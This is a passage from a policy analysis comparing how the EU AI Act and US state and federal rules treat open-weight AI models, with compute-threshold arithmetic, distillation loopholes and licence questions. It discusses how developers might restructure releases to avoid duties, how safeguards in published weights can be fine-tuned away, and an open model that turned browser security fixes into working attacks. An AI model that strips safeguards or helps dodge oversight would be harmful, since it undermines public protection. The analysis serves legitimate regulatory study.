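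Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that openness comes in degrees and that it is risky to call a model open because of a single feature, such as its licence. A legal exemption, however, needs a yes or no answer. The Commission's test gives one by combining several features, but it leaves out training data, the feature on which developers score worst.

### Restructuring to qualify

A loose definition may also encourage companies to restructure their releases to escape duties. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. One of their examples from outside AI is a 2001 Chrysler car designed so that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck rather than a passenger car.

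They argue that the Act encourages similar behaviour by not defining a free and open-source licence. A company could claim the exemption while withholding documentation or limiting access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. It could publish a model that few others can afford to run, or leave out safety classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests or output) and other tools that a business would need to use the model in the EU. A large company might also give models away to undercut smaller rivals, reducing competition while benefiting from lighter regulation.

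The Commission's guidelines, published a month after the paper, deal with some of these tactics. Models released under restrictive licences now fail the open-source test, as do models that require users to complete sign-up forms that collect personal data for commercial purposes. The test does not prevent a company from publishing a very large model without its safety tools, or from using free models against competitors.

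Yew and colleagues present the tactics as hypotheses and acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote. Most companies probably have little incentive to use these tactics. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, but the open-source exemption only spares a model provider from preparing two sets of documents and, if it is outside the EU, appointing a representative. Few companies would give away valuable weights to avoid those duties. A developer that already publishes its weights is more likely to respond, for example by replacing a custom licence with Apache 2.0. That change would benefit users, and the exemption is meant to encourage it.

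People who want a stricter test usually want it to cover training data. The main objection is that this would exclude most useful releases. If the EU adopted OSI's definition, none of the sixteen releases that Mozilla examined would qualify, although businesses and researchers can download and adapt them. The exemption would go mainly to research projects such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, the Swiss public model. Excluded developers could still publish their weights but would have some extra paperwork, so a stricter test would do less damage than its opponents fear. It might not produce much more openness either, because a developer worried about copyright claims or competitors would probably rather write two documents than disclose its data.

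## Why the EU exemption stops at models with systemic risk

A company that releases a model with systemic risk under Apache 2.0 has the same duties as one that sells access to a closed model. Open models are exempt partly because they are already transparent, but that reason becomes less convincing as the possible harm grows. Nobody has to test published weights, and tests that begin after release come too late to affect the decision to release. The Act makes providers responsible for testing models with systemic risk.

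The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

### How a model enters the class

A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact.

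Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. A model below the threshold can still be in the class, because the legal test is capability. The European Commission may add benchmarks to the test through secondary legislation. Until it does, according to the Commission, a provider has to report a model only because of the compute used to train it or to make a large modification to a model already in the class. A provider could therefore train a model as capable as the best closed ones with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and have no duty to report it.

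The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve.

### Notification and the right to contest

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Providers plan their use of computing power long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate is above 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, including during later fine-tuning. An open developer may therefore have to notify the Commission months before it has any weights to publish.

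When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider must prove this, and would usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers actual or forecast benchmark results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission informs it that it accepts the argument. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

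A provider cannot remove a model from the systemic-risk class by citing safeguards, whether it has already built them or only plans to. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks, which the provider must keep assessing, and that the safeguards are part of the risk reduction that Article 55 already requires. This rule makes particular sense for open models, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. It applies equally to closed providers, which cannot take a model out of the class by promising to monitor their users.

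The Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced, not whether it is the best. If an open model trails the best closed models by three months but is near the top of most benchmarks, its provider would have a weak argument that it does not "match" them.

### The duties that apply

Providers of open-source models with systemic risk must still meet the Article 55 duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity, and must also test their models by attacking them, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) notes. They have to keep assessing risk throughout the model's life, which the Commission interprets as starting with the large pre-training run. However, some of these duties are hard to perform once the weights are public.

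The provider of an open-source model with systemic risk also has all the duties in Articles 53 and 54 that the exemption would have lifted, and its technical documentation must describe its evaluation methods and any adversarial testing. For a Chinese developer, the largest practical change may be having to appoint a representative in the EU.

### The threshold on published figures

The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough idea of which models are above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

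6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the Chinese reasoning model R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet R1's scores on popular benchmarks were close to those of frontier models at the time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

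DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, for example, the router selects 16 of 896 experts. Because different tokens go to different experts, the model can store what it learns during training across all its parameters, while each token uses only the computation of the experts it passes through. Such a model can store far more information than a conventional model trained with the same compute, so it can be highly capable and still fall below the training-compute threshold for systemic risk.

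In the Commission's guidelines, the formula for training compute uses the total number of parameters only for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Providers of other models count the operations they actually perform. If DeepSeek had to count all 671 billion of V3's parameters, the model's training compute would be about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold at which a model is presumed to have systemic risk.

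The table applies the formula to these and later open-weight models. The figures for Kimi K2 come from *Kimi K2* (2025), those for the two V4 models from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the parameter counts for Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Parameters per token | Total parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
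| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | Not on the model card | Over 10<sup>25</sup> if above 16 trillion tokens |

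DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute is only 3% below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and training on about one trillion more tokens would put it above. The legal total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so DeepSeek could in good faith report a figure below the threshold for a model whose true total is above it.

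Kimi K3 is probably over the threshold. If Moonshot trained it on no more data than it used for Kimi K2, its pre-training compute would be just under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but with as much data as V4-Pro it would be about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Moonshot would also struggle to deny that K3 has high-impact capabilities. When K3 came out, only Claude Fable 5 scored higher on AA-Briefcase, a test of AI agents on office work.

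It is harder to tell whether several other leading open models cross the threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, compares its largest model with four open-weight competitors. That model and MiniMax-M3 each use 23 billion parameters per token, and the other three, including GLM-5.2, use between 40 and 55 billion. A model that uses 23 billion would reach the threshold only after training on about 72 trillion tokens, compared with about 42 trillion for one that uses 40 billion and about 30 trillion for one that uses 55 billion. With a training set the size of DeepSeek's, most of these models would remain below the threshold.

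A model's parameter count alone does not determine whether it reaches the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A dense model with 70 billion parameters needs about 24 trillion tokens to reach it, and V4-Pro is below it with more than twenty times as many parameters. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, nonetheless equates the threshold with models of roughly 70 billion parameters or more and concludes that Chinese models of that size have the full duties whether or not they are open.

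### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent. It can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one at a fraction of the cost. The Commission does not require providers to count the parent's training compute as part of the student's.

Suppose a company trains a private model that uses 200 billion parameters per token on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company has this parent write 2 trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It then trains a student that uses 30 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens, including the parent's text, which takes 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The student's legal total is:

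(8 × 10<sup>23</sup>) + (2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>) = 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The company could publish the student model as open source and claim the exemption. If the compute used to train the teacher model counted too, the total would be more than 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

A company that trains a model on private generated text must count the compute used to generate that text, including any samples it discards. It doesn't have to count this compute if the text is publicly accessible. The rules are stricter for merging than for distillation, because a developer that combines the weights of several models must add up the compute used to train all of them.

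There are good reasons to leave out the parent's compute. A developer that trains on another company's outputs may have no idea how much compute the parent took. If it counted, a tiny email summariser trained on a frontier model's outputs would also be above the threshold. But the exclusion also applies to very strong student models. DeepSeek made the final version of V4 by training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one. The guidelines exclude the parent's compute even when the parent and the student are the same model, so DeepSeek could probably leave out the specialists' training. It would still have to count the base model's pre-training and the final stage, in which the combined model learns from the specialists. V4-Pro is so close to the threshold that the treatment of distillation could decide whether DeepSeek has to notify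 the Commission.

The parent model may have duties of its own. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it supplies. A regulator could argue that producing a student model's training data is such a process. Even then, the duties would apply to the parent, which stays on the company's servers, and the student that anyone can download would remain exempt.

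### What designation could do

The Commission can designate strong models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, it must consider a model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, its inputs and outputs, its benchmark results, its effect on the EU market and its number of registered users, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Commission could therefore consider a mixture-of-experts model's full size, which the compute estimate leaves out, or a distilled model's test scores. According to the European Commission, models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks through their reach or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

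Reach is difficult to measure for open models. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company that sells hosted access can count its customers, but people who download weights from a public repository, or from someone else's copy, need not register with the provider. A popular open model could therefore have far more business users than a closed one without meeting this test. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes ways to measure reach. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study acknowledges that using reach more widely would cover more providers and require regulators to monitor effects on society such as bias and misinformation.

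Benchmarks are more promising, though they go out of date quickly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the same research centre, suggested combining scores from several tests into one measure and comparing it with a reference model chosen by the regulator. One suggested test is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In Moonshot's comparison of six leading models from mid-2026, all scored between 91% and 94.1% on it, so it could no longer separate them. On DeepSWE, a programming test, the same models scored from 46.2 to 73. A regulator would have to replace its tests regularly to keep such a measure useful.

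The Commission does not seem to have designated any model as having systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that an internal document gave lower priority to further rules on the designation criteria. The scientific panel, whose independent experts can alert the Commission to systemic risks, has existed only since June. In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* described first enforcement actions and requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, but mentioned no designation or formal alert.

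The timing of designation is also a much bigger problem for open models. When the Commission designates a model because of its capabilities or impact, the extra duties begin only when it informs the provider. A closed provider can still add safeguards or restrict access at that point, but an open provider may have published the weights months earlier. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but the Commission has no way to undo a release. To be useful for an open-weight model, a designation would have to come before publication, and the Commission is unlikely to know enough about a model below the threshold to act that early.

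### Irreversible release and an imperfect measure

The main argument for strict duties on powerful open models is that nobody can take published weights back. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Its developer, Z.ai, cannot withdraw that ability from people who already have the weights. Recital 110 of the Act reflects this general concern by listing release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the influences on systemic risk.

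Critics of the threshold object that training compute is a weak indicator of danger, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy". Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, although much stronger models have since come out below it. The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows quickly. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. According to an analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

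The critics are right that the measure is flawed, but that is a reason to improve it rather than to exempt open models. Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations is the simplest way to keep the class small, but it would probably make matters worse. Kimi K3 would then enter the class automatically only if it were trained on about 160 trillion tokens, and almost every open-weight model would fall outside the class, including those closest to the frontier.

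Compute still has the advantage that providers know it in advance. Benchmark results arrive only after training, though providers can wait for them before publishing a model. It would be sensible to keep a fairly low compute threshold for notification and use capability tests before release to decide which models stay in the systemic-risk class. Mistakes would then fall mostly on companies that can afford enormous training runs and have the right to contest the classification. Some of these companies are much poorer than their rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and GLM's developer, Zhipu, combined. But even the poorer companies are not the small laboratories and volunteer projects that the exemption protects.

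The Commission could set a lower threshold for open-weight models, because recital 111 allows thresholds to reflect how a provider will place a model on the market. This would directly account for the fact that releasing weights is irreversible. But it would also give developers with models near the threshold a reason to keep their weights private, when the exemption is meant to encourage open release.

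## How California, New York and Illinois treat openly released models

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI developers without exempting open-source models, which avoids the disputes over licences that the EU test creates. Their laws cover only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most open developers are not covered because their models are too small. California adopted this approach after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which open-source developers had strongly opposed.

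### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to guard against "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. No model was that large at the time, and in June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that compute.

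Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version of the bill defined this as stopping every copy and derivative on any machine that the developer or the operator of a computing cluster controlled. It made an exception for models supplied under standard licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce called the wording unnecessarily difficult to interpret. Open-source developers feared they would have to build a kill switch into the weights they published.

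The committee acknowledged that the requirement had caused "constant consternation for the open-source community" and proposed amendments to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. The final bill applied the same limit to the original model, so a developer would have had to be able to switch off the model on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers.

### Who answered for derivatives

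Assigning responsibility for altered copies was harder. The final bill's term "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. Below that level, someone who modified a model had no developer duties.

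The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. It noted that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone else could therefore change a model's behaviour with far less retraining than it would take to make them responsible for the model.

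The $10 million figure was added later and seems to have introduced a drafting mistake. Read literally, the final bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded nearly every fine-tuned model. But the bill still required the original developer to test for the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards.

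### Why open-source developers still objected

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have required the developer to take reasonable care to put safeguards on the model and its derivatives. The developer of a closed model could have pointed to its monitoring and its power to cut off users, but the developer of an open model would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe even after other people had retrained it.

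On 8 August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill needed improvement "so that it does not harm the open-source community". Wiener amended it a week later. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. The final bill also required "reasonable care" instead of the "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe required in the June version.

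These changes reduced the legal risk for open developers but did not remove it. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which came to at least $10 million for a model trained from scratch, and a court could also award damages. Mozilla still warned of serious harm to open source in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to the governor. A coalition had objected more broadly to an earlier version in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*. The coalition conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but argued that the bill's liability rules were incompatible with how people had distributed open-source software for decades.

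By August the complaint about a kill switch was out of date, but the complaint about derivatives still applied. The bill placed a heavier burden on open developers because the safeguards on their models are easier to remove. That was defensible for a model that could help cause mass casualties after a little fine-tuning, since its developer could never take it back. The bill's weakness was that developers had to judge in advance whether changes they could not foresee would create an "unreasonable risk", and they faced large penalties if a court later disagreed.

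Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose report of June 2025 became the basis for SB 53.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 focuses on disclosure. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). A company that trains one is a "frontier developer", or a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

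Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. An ordinary model card can contain all of this. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect employees who raise concerns. "Catastrophic risk" means, broadly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful oversight, or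 escaping control.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Under SB 53, only large frontier developers face civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A small non-profit that published a frontier model without a transparency report would violate SB 53, but the state could not fine it under that law. If the non-profit punished an employee for reporting a danger, the employee could still sue.

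Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models. A large developer must review its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model, but it writes its own framework for that decision. It could lawfully publish the weights of a model with serious known risks if its framework allowed this and it described the assessment results honestly.

### Open release counts as deployment

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...". People can do all four with downloadable weights, so an open release is a deployment. A developer therefore cannot avoid the transparency report on the grounds that it only published the weights and did not run a service.

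The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, such as sending weights to a testing company. A public release for general use does not fit this exclusion, whatever its licence.

Nothing else in SB 53 depends on whether a model is open. The law mentions open source only in a list of groups whose views the state's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the definitions. Small open developers get their protection from the thresholds, and legislators widened that protection while the bill was under discussion. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed duties on models below the compute threshold (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In the law's findings, they said they aimed to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier".

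This implicit exemption is easier to apply than the EU's because nobody has to decide whether Kimi K3's licence is open enough, and a developer gains nothing by rewriting its licence. But it protects small closed developers that offer the public none of the benefits of open release. It also doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. The legislators admitted in the same findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

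### The security duty covers unreleased weights

A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. Without the word "unreleased", open developers would have a duty to prevent the copying that they invite.

The duty still applies to an open developer in two situations. Before release, the developer must protect the weights as a closed developer would. After release, the security practices in its framework still cover any versions it holds but never published, such as one from before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

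Published weights could still be involved in one type of reportable incident, an "unauthorized" modification that results in death or injury. Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to modify a model, so a stranger's change would probably not qualify. A change that a more restrictive licence forbids could qualify, which gives a cautious developer a small reason to prefer a permissive licence.

### Do developers have to report on strangers' changes?

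SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Critics could object that this makes the original developer responsible for other people's versions. Thousands of people may fine-tune a popular open model, and its developer cannot track them all.

The enacted wording does not support this objection. A frontier developer must publish the report before or while "deploying" the modified version, which means making it available to someone. If a stranger retrains an open model and uploads the result, the stranger has deployed it. The original developer would have to report only on modified versions that it released itself. The wording is slightly less clear where it requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when "its frontier models" have changed enough to need a new report, but that passage refers back to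 the reporting duty, which depends on deployment.

SB 53 has the opposite problem, because often nobody has to report on a modified version. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a frontier model. A person who strips the safeguards from an open frontier model with a few hours of fine-tuning uses far less than that. Neither that person nor the original developer has to report on the modified model, even though it may be much more dangerous than the original.

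The same gap can occur with much larger modifications. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and an American company then spends another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> on improving it. The total is:

(6 × 10<sup>25</sup>) + (5 × 10<sup>25</sup>) = 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The adapted model seems to be a frontier model, because the law counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. But neither company used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on its own, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer. California's attorney general could argue that the original developer's compute should count toward the American company's total, and the definitions leave some room for that. The question could become important because so many large American open models are adapted from Chinese ones.

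Incident reporting is the only duty of the original developer that may extend to models other people have modified. The developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, which could include modified copies, although it may never learn of incidents involving copies it cannot monitor.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The 2025 version required developers to test whether others could modify a model, or use it to create another frontier model, in ways that increased the risk of critical harm, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. It also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from an existing one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

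Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's closely and omits both of those provisions. A small open model distilled from a frontier model is now exempt from the Act as long as its own training compute stays below the threshold.

Hochul also wrote in her signing memo that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe "limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". This suggests she expected developers to report at least some incidents involving other people's versions. The amended Act omits the memo's wording, but it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, which for an open developer could be whoever removed the safeguards.

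Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first of the three laws to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The Illinois entries in the table come from the engrossed bill, an intermediate version published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

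| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Open-source exemption | None | None | None |
| Other exemptions | None for types of developer | Academic research at New York colleges; the Empire AI consortium | None for types of developer |
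| Derivatives | New report only for versions the developer deploys | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Weight security | Unreleased weights only | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
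| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

New York's exemptions depend on who develops a model, not on how they release it. Empire AI is a state-supported research computing consortium. Few universities could afford a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a university in another state that completed one would not be exempt.

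The Illinois text differs from the others in its definition of "deploy", which excludes access given mainly for researching a model as well as for developing or evaluating it. A company might publish weights under a research-only licence and claim that it had not deployed the model. If that argument succeeded, Illinois would reward the kind of restrictive licence that disqualifies a model from the EU exemption. The argument would be weak if anyone could download the weights, because the company would know that many people wanted the model for other purposes.

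Audits should not be especially difficult for open developers, because the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and published the required reports, and does not ask it to control downloaded copies. The company must keep each audit report for as long as the model "is deployed" plus five years, but it is unclear when that period ends if other people continue to host the weights.

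### Who is covered in late 2026

Only California's law is in force in December 2026, and it probably covers none of the leading open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B is well below the compute threshold, and Kimi K3 would reach it only if it was trained on nearly five times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. K3's developer may therefore have the full systemic-risk duties in the EU and none under the state laws. Amazon's Ergo is harder to classify. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, so Ergo's status depends only on its training compute.

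Some companies that publish open weights are covered because of their closed models. OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer, but this does not make its smaller gpt-oss models subject to SB 53, because the framework and the transparency reports concern frontier models.

An open-weight model could enter the class through a much larger training run. With the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, a model would have to use about 500 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as V4-Pro:

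6 × (5.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Long reinforcement learning runs could also take a developer over the threshold, because their compute counts toward the total. A company could also release the weights of a model that is already above the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3 was above it, so releasing its weights would count as deploying a frontier model. If the developer were foreign, the state would also need a way to enforce its law abroad.

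Open developers have recently moved further below the compute threshold, because mixture-of-experts models need much less compute. If GLM 5.3, which produced working attacks on Firefox, uses about 55 billion parameters per token, it would need about 300 trillion training tokens to be covered. That parameter count would match the largest comparable model from mid-2026. The state laws therefore spare open developers most of their burdens by leaving out some of the models that most concern governments.

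Legislators could lower the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Verification is hard even for an open-weight model if the developer withholds the number of training tokens.

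## The US federal review of frontier models and its exemption for open models

The federal government runs a voluntary review of some frontier models before their release, focused on cyberattack risks. It reportedly exempts open-weight models entirely. The White House has not published the review's rules, so nearly all public information about the exemption comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

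### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review.

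They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
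- help the government choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The order does not mention open models. Under its terms, the section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing a mandatory licence to develop, publish or distribute a model, but this limit applies only to that section. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require licences for two hosted Anthropic models, and Anthropic temporarily shut them down.

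The framework is voluntary, but companies have reason to cooperate. Industry executives consider it risky to bypass the review, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal.

### Which models the framework covers

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and discussed it with leading AI companies on 4 August. According to Ramkumar's sources, it covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Three people also told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

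The exemption does not seem to depend on a model's licence. Ramkumar describes the exempt models as ones that people can download, run and customise. If the framework uses the same description, a model under Meta's Llama licence would be exempt from the US review even though it fails the EU's open-source test. The framework covers only American models, so Chinese models fall outside it whether they are open or closed.

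It is unclear how the framework treats a company that offers a model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights later. If promising to publish were enough to qualify for the exemption, a company could avoid review by promising and then delaying.

The meaning of "state-of-the-art" is also uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order does not publicly define a covered model, and that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit models. They also warned that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

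The exemption matters more if the standard for review stays fixed than if it rises as the best models improve. Open models would reach a fixed standard some months after closed ones, and only the exemption would then keep them out of the review. If the standard rises, most open models would fall below it even without the exemption, even after gaining abilities that had worried the government a few months earlier.

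Open-weight models could later face review if their abilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news report based on American coverage.

### Secrecy since August

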